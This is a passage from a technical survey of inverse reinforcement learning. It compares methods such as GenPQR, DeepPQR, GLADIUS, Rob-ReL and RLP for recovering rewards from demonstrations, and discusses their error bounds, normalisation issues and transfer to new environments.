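The choice of anchor does not affect comparisons between policies in the same environment, because shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return. Starting from the town, staying forever beats moving every day by 2.16 under both rewards in the table and under plain log π. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) builds on this to give confidence intervals for such differences, using log π as a stand-in for the reward. This works even when flexible machine-learning methods are used to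 estimate the policy and the transitions.

### From demonstrations to a reward

GenPQR needs only the expert's recorded transitions (s, a, s').

1. Train a classifier that outputs a probability for each action, and take the logarithm, log π̂(a|s).
2. Start with Ŵ = 0. For every recorded transition, compute the target log π̂(a|s) − g(s) + γ·Σ_{a'} ν(a'|s')·Ŵ(s',a'). Fit a new Ŵ by regressing the targets on (s,a), and repeat this K times.
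3. Insert Ŵ into the formula for the reward.

GenPQR can use any classifier and any regression method. DeepPQR, an older method by Geng and colleagues, also starts from an estimated policy, but it then learns the value of the anchor action only from transitions in which the expert took that action. Finally, it trains another network to predict the average value of the next state. GenPQR learns from all the transitions and does not train this final network.

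The guarantee limits the root-mean-square error of the reward over the state-action pairs in the data. With n transitions, and ignoring logarithms and constants, the error is at most about

√(C_ν·C_cov)/(1 − γ) · ( ε_F + √(d_F/n) + √(d_π/(p·n)) ).

d_π and d_F, which measure the complexity of the classifier's and the regression's function classes, appear in place of the number of states.

The last term in the brackets is the error of the estimated policy. It contains p, the smallest probability the expert gives to any action, because a small error in a tiny probability causes a large error in its logarithm. The middle term is the statistical error of the regressions. If every round uses fresh data, n becomes n/K in this term.

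The first term, ε_F, would remain even with unlimited data. Each round of step 2 turns one function into another, and the regression can represent the new function only if it belongs to the chosen class. ε_F is the largest error this can cause in one round. The full theorem also has a term for the error from stopping after K rounds, which shrinks as γ^K. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce it by a factor of about 100.

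The factor in front of the brackets measures coverage. C_ν is the largest ratio ν(a|s)/π(a|s), so it is large if the reference policy often takes actions the expert seldom takes. C_cov multiplies this by two similar ratios for states. If the anchor is an action the expert takes in only 1% of visits to some state, C_ν is 100, and at γ = 0.9 the whole factor is at least 1,000.

One of the state ratios is infinite for some natural anchors. In John Rust's 1987 bus engine problem, a standard test problem from economics, a manager decides in each period whether to replace a bus engine or keep maintaining it. An agent that always replaced the engine would, in the long run, visit only the state with a new engine. The real manager also visits other states, where the ratio of the manager's visits to the agent's is infinite. The proof does not need this ratio. With the error in W expanded step by step,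 the bound needs only a limit on how much more often ν, started from the recorded data, can reach a pair than the data contain it. That limit is finite for the buses, and the paper already uses it for the regression errors.

DeepPQR's theorem applies only to one type of two-layer network, and it requires the error in log π̂ to be small in every state, visited or not.

### Experiments with GenPQR

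*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares the two methods in DeepPQR's synthetic environment, which has five continuous state variables, five actions and an anchor with zero reward. Both methods started from the same estimated policy, and each trajectory had ten steps. The table gives the mean squared error of the reward, averaged over 100 runs.

| Trajectories | Share of anchor actions | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
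|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The advantage is largest when anchor actions are scarce. In the last row, both methods' rewards had the same correlation with the truth, 0.73.

The anchor action becomes rarer as the number of actions grows. With 2,500 trajectories, increasing the number of actions from five to 40 reduced the number of recorded anchor actions from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

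A test with 20 actions took the normalisation from a second dataset, which recorded states and rewards but not actions. A hospital might have such records, with patients' conditions and outcomes but not their treatments. If the same kind of expert produced both datasets, the average reward in a state is Σ_a π(a|s)·r(s,a), so the learner can use the expert's policy as ν and the average recorded reward as g. With 2,500 trajectories of behaviour, DeepPQR had an error of 2.25 and GenPQR with the anchor had an error of 0.44. With the second dataset in place of the anchor, GenPQR's error was 0.45 from 100 extra trajectories and 0.21 from 5,000. It would have been 0.10 if π and g were known exactly.

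The classifier and regression method can matter as much as the choice between the two algorithms. In a comparison with 1,000 trajectories, GenPQR's error was 0.37 with a simple cloned policy and neural regression, but 1.07 with boosted decision trees, worse than DeepPQR's 0.79. In all these tests the expert really was a softmax agent, and the learner knew the discount factor and the amount of noise.

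### Fitting the policy and the values together

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) solves the anchor-action problem by training one network for Q with a single loss. This loss trains the softmax of Q to predict the expert's actions, and trains Q to satisfy its defining equation at the anchor action, where the reward is known.

As in the neural version of the linear program, the value at a single recorded next state replaces the average of V(s'), so the squared error in the second part also includes the variance of V(s'). Their algorithm, GLADIUS, trains a second network to predict the average and uses the prediction to subtract the variance. GenPQR avoids the problem because each regression holds the previous Ŵ fixed and automatically averages over next states, but this approach introduces ε_F.

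Kang and colleagues prove that the root-mean-square error of Q over the expert's data has one term that falls as 1/√N with N samples and another that shrinks as training steps increase. The proof assumes that the Q network can represent the true Q and that both networks can take any values at the recorded points. In a continuous environment, the second assumption works against the correction because each state-action pair has only one recorded next state. A network that flexible can match this single outcome instead of the average, so the subtracted variance goes to zero. The rate therefore depends on constants that may grow as data accumulate.

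In tests on the bus problem with 1,000 simulated buses, GLADIUS learned rewards that were off by 0.5% on average when mileage was the only state variable. With 100 irrelevant variables added, which makes about 10¹³⁰ possible states, the error was 11%, compared with 289% for a method that fits only the manager's actions. The network can therefore learn to ignore many irrelevant variables, but these tests don't show how well the method works when the reward depends on a hundred variables.

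The averages also give most weight to common states. Among about 11,300 recorded decisions to keep maintaining an engine, one occurred at mileage 8 and none at mileage 9 or 10. At mileage 10, the estimated reward was −9.36 instead of −10, an error of 6%.

### Why the lower bound does not apply

In the courier's villages, learning the feasible set takes a number of queries proportional to S. S does not appear in the guarantee for GenPQR because the assumptions and the goal are different.

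| | Lower bound for the feasible set | Guarantee for GenPQR |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Exactly optimal | Softmax, with known noise |
| Actions she takes | Possibly one per state | All, with probability at least p |
| Her policy across states | Any optimal policy | Close to a learnable class |
| Target | All feasible rewards | One normalised reward |
| Error | Worst reward in either set | Average over visited pairs |

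The third row contributes most to removing S. If the policy could change freely from village to village, d_π would grow with the number of villages, which would bring S back. The softmax model helps prevent this because the zero reward no longer explains every policy. A softmax expert with zero reward chooses all actions equally often. Where an odd courier prefers the track by a tiny margin, she now takes it only slightly more than half the time.

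A linear MDP supplies both function classes that GenPQR needs. If the expert's reward is linear in the features, her Q-function is too, so d parameters determine her policy. W is then log π − g plus another linear function with d more parameters, and ε_F is zero for a class of this form.

The measure of error also matters, because root-mean-square error, like the compatibility score, gives little weight to mistakes about rare states. Suppose a courier takes the road with probability 0.9 in 999 villages and 0.1 in the last, and a learner misses the exception. With the track as an anchor worth 0, the learner's reward for the road in that village is 2.2 instead of −2.2, but the root-mean-square error over the courier's data is only 0.044.

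A softmax expert's true reward is usually not feasible. With moving as the anchor, the courier in the town earns 1.56 on average, while staying there forever would earn 2.16, so her own reward has a non-compatibility score of 0.60. A softmax expert never gives up more return than she gains from the bonus for varying her actions, so the score is at most log A/(1 − γ) for A actions, which is 1.39 here.

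### Experts who make no mistakes

If the expert never takes some action, that action's log-probability is minus infinity. In practice the learner sets a floor under the estimated probabilities, and the floor determines the reward, because the demonstrations support any large number equally well. For a courier who always takes the road, with the track as an anchor whose reward is 0, a floor of 0.01 gives the road a reward of 4.6, and a floor of 0.001 gives it 6.9.

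Experts who are good but not perfect cause a milder form of the problem. An action that is worse by ten units of noise has a probability p of about 1 in 22,000, and the number of demonstrations that the bound requires grows in proportion to 1/p. The method therefore works best when demonstrators make mistakes fairly often, although the feasible set was designed for near-perfect experts.

### The wrong kind of noise

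The learner cannot determine the amount of noise from choices alone, but misjudging only that amount does limited damage. When g = 0, the error multiplies every reward by the same number, so the ranking of policies does not change.

A mistake about the form of the noise is worse. Suppose a courier picks the better of two routes in each village, except on one day in ten, when she chooses at random. She takes the better route 95% of the time, whether it is better by 0.01 or by 10. The softmax model turns both preferences into the same difference, log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9. The ranking of the routes is still right in a problem with a single decision, but when today's choice affects tomorrow's, the sizes of these differences matter and the learned reward can get trade-offs wrong.

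No test on the demonstrations can detect that an agent's policy is not a softmax policy for its own reward, because any policy that uses every action is exactly the softmax policy for some reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* acknowledges that in this case the recovered reward is well defined but need not be the agent's own.

The airline study by Geng and colleagues may be an example. They learned rewards from the market entries of 11 airlines across 1,770 city pairs, then predicted how entry would change with more non-stop competitors. The predicted likelihood of entry fell for most airlines, as one would expect, but rose for American Airlines. The researchers suspect factors missing from their data, such as something that attracts both American and its competitors to the same routes. The model can represent such a factor only as a preference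 for competition.

### When the normalisation starts to matter

Kang and colleagues argue that as long as the environment stays the same, copying the expert is enough, and is easier than recovering a reward. If the transitions change, a recovered reward can predict what the expert would do, but the prediction depends on how the reward is normalised, and the expert's choices contain no information about that.

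Suppose a flood closes the way out of the marsh, so the courier stays there whichever action she takes. Now only the actions' immediate rewards matter. If moving earns nothing, staying is better by 0.305, and she should stay put 58% of the time. If staying earns nothing, trying to move is better by 0.470, and she should stay put only 38% of the time. The two rewards fit her past behaviour equally well but imply opposite preferences after the flood.

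Economists can often justify an anchor because a firm that stays out of a market earns nothing from it. For a driver or a surgeon, it is harder to name an action whose reward is known in every state, because even doing nothing has consequences. All of these methods also take the discount factor as given, and van der Laan and colleagues note that identifying it from choices requires additional assumptions or other information.

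## Using approximately compatible rewards in a new environment

A learned reward is meant to guide decisions after the environment changes, but it can lead to bad ones, as the muffin eater example shows. Her true reward is 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. Suppose the muffins have run out, and an agent orders for her using a learned reward with a non-compatibility score of 0.01. If that reward is (0.99, 1, −1), the agent correctly orders the cake. If it is (0.99, −1, 1), which has the same score, the agent orders the soup, and she gets 1.99 less reward than she would from the cake.

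A stricter test would not have prevented this, because half of the feasible set, by volume, also ranks the soup above the cake.

### Planning for the worst compatible reward

Most IRL methods take one reward that fits the demonstrations and plan as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a more cautious rule, which picks the policy that does best in the worst case over all rewards that fit. How well this rule performs depends on the metric used.

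The simplest choice is to maximise the lowest return over the feasible rewards. A reward of 1 for the muffin and −1 for both other dishes is feasible, so the cake, the soup and every random mixture of the two have a worst-case return of −1, and the criterion does not distinguish between them. It fails in other environments too, because a constant reward of −1 fits every expert and gives every policy a return of −H. Unless the user excludes such rewards, all policies have the same worst-case return.

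Regret avoids the problem. Under a reward r, the regret of a policy π in an environment with new transitions p' is

J*(r; p') − J^π(r; p'),

and adding a constant to the reward does not change it. Ordering the cake risks a regret of 2, since the soup might be worth 1 and the cake −1. Ordering the soup risks 2 as well. If the agent orders the cake with probability q, its worst regret is 2·max(q, 1 − q), which is smallest for an even mixture, where it equals 1. The mixture hedges but adds no knowledge. Under the true reward it loses 0.995 on average, and half the time she still gets the soup.

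### When a positive threshold adds to the risk

Allowing approximately compatible rewards doesn't increase the worst regret here. If the muffin is worth 1, any values for the cake and the soup are feasible even at Δ = 0, so the worst regret is the same as at Δ = 0.01.

The threshold Δ matters when the expert's choice does contain information. If only the cake has run out, ordering the muffin loses nothing under any feasible reward, and at most Δ under any reward in the compatible set R_Δ. A change in the environment can magnify that small loss. Suppose the steady courier starts each day in one of 1,000 equally likely villages, and rewards may differ freely between them. A reward that makes the track better by 2 in a single village scores only 0.002, so it is compatible at Δ = 0.01. If the courier's new job starts in that village every day, copying her old choice loses 2 a day under this reward.

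One can bound the damage when only the starting distribution changes. The score is a sum over the states the expert visits,

C(r) = Σ_h Σ_s d_h^E(s) · ℓ_h(s),

where ℓ_h(s) is what she gives up by her choice in state s at step h if she acts optimally afterwards. None of these losses is negative. If her policy now reaches each state at most ρ times as often as before, copying her therefore loses at most ρΔ under any compatible reward. In the villages ρ is 1,000.

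This brings back some of the extra demonstrations that the score was meant to avoid. The number of demonstrations needed grows as 1/ε², so a learner that needs scores ρ times as accurate needs ρ² times as many demonstrations. This is less of a problem when rewards share parameters. If all the villages share one θ, the steady courier loses the same amount wherever she starts, so the score already shows the full loss.

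When the transitions also change, the losses ℓ_h(s) change and the bound no longer applies. Under the sale reward, the courier in the two-step trip has a score of 0, but copying her loses 0.2 once snow makes the road unreliable.

### Feedback that narrows the set

A single comparison would let the agent choose between the cake and the soup. If the muffin eater says she likes the cake at least as much as the soup, ordering the cake has a regret of 0 under every remaining reward. Watching her order once when there are no muffins is about as good. If she chooses the cake, the regret of ordering it is at most whatever error she might have made. Watching the friend with the same tastes, who eats the cake at a loss of at most 0.05, limits that regret to 0.05.

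Lazzati and Metelli treat every piece of such feedback as restricting the true reward to a set, and the learner intersects these sets. For a demonstrator with a known maximum loss t, the set is the compatible set at threshold t. They represent the intended use of the reward as a loss function, such as regret in the new environment, and call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. The uninformativeness is 1 for the muffin demonstrations and falls to 0 after the comparison.

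Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, had already compared sources of data by the ambiguity they leave about the reward and asked whether that ambiguity affects a given task. Lazzati and Metelli object that this approach gives only a yes-or-no answer. The example of the friend who eats the cake shows why a number is useful. Some remaining rewards still favour the soup, so the ambiguity does affect the choice, but the resulting loss is at most 0.05.

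The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much more return one given policy earns than another under the unknown reward, which is a narrower task than planning.

1. Estimate the visiting frequencies of all the policies involved from recorded trajectories.
2. Explore each demonstrator's environment without a reward to estimate its transitions.
3. Find the smallest and the largest difference in return over all rewards that fit the feedback.
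4. Report the midpoint, with half the distance between the extremes as the possible error.

The midpoint halves the worst error. A learner that picks an arbitrary fitting reward might pick one extreme when the truth is the other.

In a small experiment, a simulated person named Alice cares about three kinds of objects on a three-lane road. Her true preference for always steering right over always steering left was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback narrowed this value to between −0.62 and 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned 0.2, with an error of up to 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have given an error of up to 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback did not establish which policy Alice prefers. The experiment used the exact policies and transitions, so it illustrates the method but does not test how much data the method needs.

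For tabular MDPs, they prove that Rob-ReL gets within ε of the best worst-case error from about

SAH⁵ · log(1/δ) / (ε²ξ²)

trajectories of each policy, and about SAH⁵(S + log(1/δ))/(ε²ξ²) exploration episodes in each demonstrator's environment. Here ξ is the slack, meaning that some reward satisfies every constraint with at least ξ to spare. A demonstrator's loss cannot be negative, so the slack is at most the tolerance t. The guarantee therefore excludes an exactly optimal expert, for whom t = 0, and a tolerance of 0.01 multiplies the data by at least 10,000. Here a larger compatible set makes the computation more stable, although it also makes the answer less precise.

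### The worst reward is hard to find

Rob-ReL can find its two extremes because the set of fitting rewards is convex and, since the two policies it compares are fixed, the difference in their returns is linear in the reward. A learner that has only the CATY-IRL test could do the same using the cuts from rejected rewards.

Regret is harder because it compares a policy with the best policy for each reward. To find the worst case for π, the learner has to compute

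max over r in R_Δ of max over π' of ( J^{π'}(r; p') − J^π(r; p') ).

For one fixed competitor π', this is again a linear problem, but with 10 states, four actions and 10 steps there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic competitors, about 10⁶⁰. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* describes the same difficulty geometrically, noting that J*(r; p') is convex in r and that maximising a convex function is generally hard. The maximum is at a corner of the set, and a search that climbs from corner to corner can stop at one that is higher than its neighbours but not the highest. Linear features make the search space smaller, but with 20 features and 10 steps it still has 200 dimensions.

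An incomplete search can underestimate the policy's worst-case regret, because it finds a reward under which the policy does badly but doesn't rule out a worse one. A guarantee requires an upper bound on that regret. For the same reason, a learner with estimated scores should use the higher cut-off, Δ + ε, so that the search covers every compatible reward.

The problem becomes manageable if the policy only has to do at least as well as some reference policy b in the new environment. The learner then chooses the policy π that maximises the smallest value of J^π(r; p') − J^b(r; p') across the compatible rewards. This difference is linear in the reward and in the policy's occupancy measure, so standard methods for two-player games can solve the problem by alternating between a linear search for the reward and ordinary planning. The resulting policy is never worse than b under any compatible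 reward, because b has a difference of 0. Where the demonstrations contain no information, however, the agent follows b, so if b orders soup, the agent will keep ordering soup.

Weichao Zhou and Wenchao Li proposed training two neural network policies and a reward network together. The reward network is trained to find a reward that still explains the demonstrations well but gives one policy, the antagonist, the largest lead over the other, the protagonist. The protagonist is then trained to reduce that lead. The antagonist stands in for the best policy, so the measured regret is too low whenever the antagonist is not trained well enough to be optimal. The reward network can also miss the worst reward. Their theoretical conditions concern the solution of this game, while the support for the networks that training produces is experimental.

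### Averaging over the feasible set

Minimising average regret is much easier. A policy's regret under a reward r is the optimal return J*(r; p') minus the policy's own return, and the average of J*(r; p') does not depend on the policy. Because return is linear in the reward, a policy's average return over a set of rewards equals its return under the set's average reward, or centroid. A policy that is optimal for the centroid therefore minimises average regret, and finding it requires solving only one planning problem.

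Averaging uniformly over the muffin eater's feasible rewards between −1 and 1 gives the muffin a value of ½ and the cake and the soup −¼ each. Without the muffin, both remaining dishes have an average regret of ¼. This tie correctly reflects the lack of evidence, but it means the soup could still be chosen.

The answer depends on how one weights the rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* argues that drawing every entry uniformly from −1 to 1 is biased. Suppose a traveller can stay in one place forever for a fixed daily reward, or move to another place and collect the better of two daily rewards there. If later rewards count almost as much as early ones, moving is best for two thirds of random draws. Each of the two policies that move is therefore optimal for a third of the draws, while each of the two that stay is optimal for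 only a sixth. The paper instead limits the size of the optimal values and of the losses from deviating, which gives every deterministic policy the same weight. It is debatable whether the uniform weighting is a defect, because a traveller with random tastes would have more reason to move.

With the new weights, the centroid has a simple formula for each of three models of the expert. The formulas leave out a shift and a positive scale factor, which don't affect the choice of policy.

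| Model of the expert | Average reward for action a in a visited state s |
|---|---|
| Optimal and deterministic | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for any other |
| Softmax, with a bonus for varying her actions | log π(a\|s) |
| Softmax over ordinary optimal values | log( π(a\|s) / max_{a'} π(a'\|s) ) |

The two softmax formulas assume that the expert visits every state. If the model of the expert is right, planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is also optimal for her true reward.

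In a changed environment, these rewards favour repeating the expert's actions in the states she visited, whatever those actions now lead to. In the two-step courier example, taking the road earns 1 and taking the track earns 0. Selling in town earns 1 and resting there earns 0. She never visited the marsh, so each action there earns ½. In the snow, the road returns 1 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 1.65 and the track returns 0.75, so the agent takes the road. This is the right choice if she dislikes the track, but if she cares only about sales, the road returns 0.2 less than the track.

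#### Data and simulations

For an optimal expert, the learner only needs to see every state she visits. If a recorded trip passes through the rarest of these states with probability p_min, the learner recovers the centroid exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

log(S_E/δ) / p_min

trips, where S_E is the number of states she visits. If each trip passes through one of 1,000 equally likely villages, this comes to about 9,900 trips for δ = 0.05. S_E itself appears only in the logarithm, but p_min falls in proportion to the number of villages. The theorem also requires each trip to last at least S steps, which ensures that p_min is positive.

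Softmax experts take more data because the learner has to estimate probabilities. For the version with the bonus, the stated number of trips is

16 · log²(4SA/δ) / (ε² · p_min · π_min),

where π_min is a lower limit on the probability of any action. With 1,000 states, two actions, p_min = 0.001, π_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2.3 billion. The bound for the other softmax model is about twice as large. (The two steps of the published proof actually combine to give π_min² in the denominator, but a bound on relative errors restores the stated rate.)

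The simulations used a 10-by-10 grid with five actions, and the new environment reversed the direction of the four arrow actions. The researchers compared planning for the centroid with a policy whose occupancy measure came as close as possible to the expert's. The two policies looked similar, but the centroid policy treated all visited states alike, while the other returned to those the expert had visited most. When an obstacle blocked the way, the agent with the centroid log π settled for nearby states at a discount factor of 0.9 and went around the obstacle at 0.99. An arbitrary feasible reward produced behaviour that bore little resemblance to the expert's. The paper presents these results as pictures, without performance scores under a true reward, so they don't measure how well the method serves the expert's goals.

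The method is limited to tabular MDPs, and the paper leaves open what further structure would extend it to large ones. Part of the difficulty is that the method gives every policy equal weight. A courier who takes the road in 999 villages and the track in one is then as likely as a courier who takes the road in all 1,000, so her choices in 999 villages give no information about her choice in the last. Features could carry information between villages only if the weights favoured some policies over others.

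### Transfer guarantees in small environments

Even after choosing which feasible reward to use, a learner must estimate it from data, and planning with the estimate can favor actions whose rewards are overestimated. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on how much the agent can lose this way, including after a move to a new environment. They use the stricter definition of feasibility, under which a value function V and a set of penalties for deviating determine each reward, so the pair serves as its label. For example, the muffin eater's true reward has a value of 1 and penalties of 0.01 for the cake and 2 for the soup.

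The learner has to reproduce the reward that belongs to each label. For a policy π, the distance between a true reward r and its estimate r̂ is

d^π(r, r̂) = max_h E_{s∼π} | V_h^π(s; r) − V_h^π(s; r̂) |,

the difference in the value of following π from step h onward, averaged over the states where π might then be. The distance between the two collections is the largest such difference over all labels. This is stricter than the Hausdorff distance, which lets each reward match whichever estimate is nearest. It also detects errors that an earlier distance for online IRL misses entirely. In some problems the earlier distance is 0 and the new one is 1.

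A small distance is not enough for safe planning, since the estimate might be accurate along good policies and far too high elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues therefore also require r̂ to be no higher than r for any action. Suppose π is optimal for r, d^π(r, r̂) is at most ε, and planning finds a policy π̂ within ε' of optimal for r̂. Then

J*(r) = J^π(r) ≤ J^π(r̂) + ε ≤ J^π̂(r̂) + ε + ε' ≤ J^π̂(r) + ε + ε'.

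The last step needs r̂ ≤ r. An estimate that is too low for a bad action does no harm.

Their offline algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), achieves both properties using recorded trajectories from a behaviour policy. Each visited state also has a label that gives either the expert's own action or whether the expert would ever take the recorded action.

1. Estimate the transitions, and which actions the expert takes, from the recorded frequencies.
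2. For each label, insert these estimates into the explicit formula for a feasible reward.
3. Subtract an uncertainty penalty that is large for rarely recorded actions and shrinks as data accumulate.

The online algorithm, Reward Learning with Exploration (RLE), first explores without a reward to find a policy that covers the environment well. It collects data with that policy while querying the expert, then runs RLP.

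The table gives the main terms of the bounds for recovering all labels, without constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Episodes that are enough | Episodes that any algorithm needs |
|---|---|---|
| RLP, fixed data | H⁴S²C*/ε² | H²SC*·min(S, A)/ε² |
| RLE, exploration | H⁴S²A/ε² | H³SA·min(S, A)/ε² |

C* limits how much more often, on average, the policy of interest visits state-action pairs than the behaviour policy does. If the data are the expert's own trips and one evaluates only her policy, H³S²/ε² episodes are enough. The RLE theorem gives its rate only for ε up to H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶. With H = 10, S = 100 and A = 4, this limit is about 2 × 10⁻²⁵, where the rate exceeds 10⁵⁷ episodes, so the theorem provides little information about any accuracy one could reach in practice.

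#### When the environments are similar enough

To transfer a reward, the old and new environments must have the same states and actions, but their transitions may differ. With fixed data, a policy must visit each state-action pair in the new environment at most C times as often as the behaviour policy visited it in the old one. With online data collection, this bound only needs to hold with some policy in the old environment in place of the behaviour policy.

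In the courier's snow, a policy of taking the road and selling wherever it leads ends in the marsh 70% of the time. An explorer in the old environment can reach the marsh only by the track. If the explorer takes the road on five days out of twelve and the track on the other seven, and always sells, no pair is more than 2.4 times as common in the snow as in the explorer's data, and no other plan gives a lower maximum. If the only data are the courier's own trips, C is infinite because those trips never reach the marsh.

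If a policy that is near-optimal for r in the new environment meets the condition, planning there with r̂ produces a policy that is near-optimal for r. This takes about H⁴S²AC/ε² episodes offline and about HSAC(C + H³S)/ε² online.

These guarantees limit the error in estimating each reward but do not identify which reward is the expert's. With the muffin gone, C is 1 for a learner that has tried the cake, and there are no transitions left to estimate. RLP can then accurately reproduce both the true reward and the feasible reward (1, −1, 0.99), but someone who picks the second label still orders the soup. Metelli and colleagues avoided this problem in 2021 by assuming that every reward that explains the expert's behavior in the old environment also explains it in the new one, which is false in the muffin example.

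The results also cover only tabular MDPs, and Zhao and colleagues leave function approximation to future work. Restricting the value functions in the labels to a family with d parameters would replace one factor of S with roughly d, but another factor of S would remain. C can also grow with S. For example, if the old environment led to S states equally often, the behaviour policy's visits were split evenly among them, and the new environment always leads to the same state, then C is at least S and the offline bound grows as S³.
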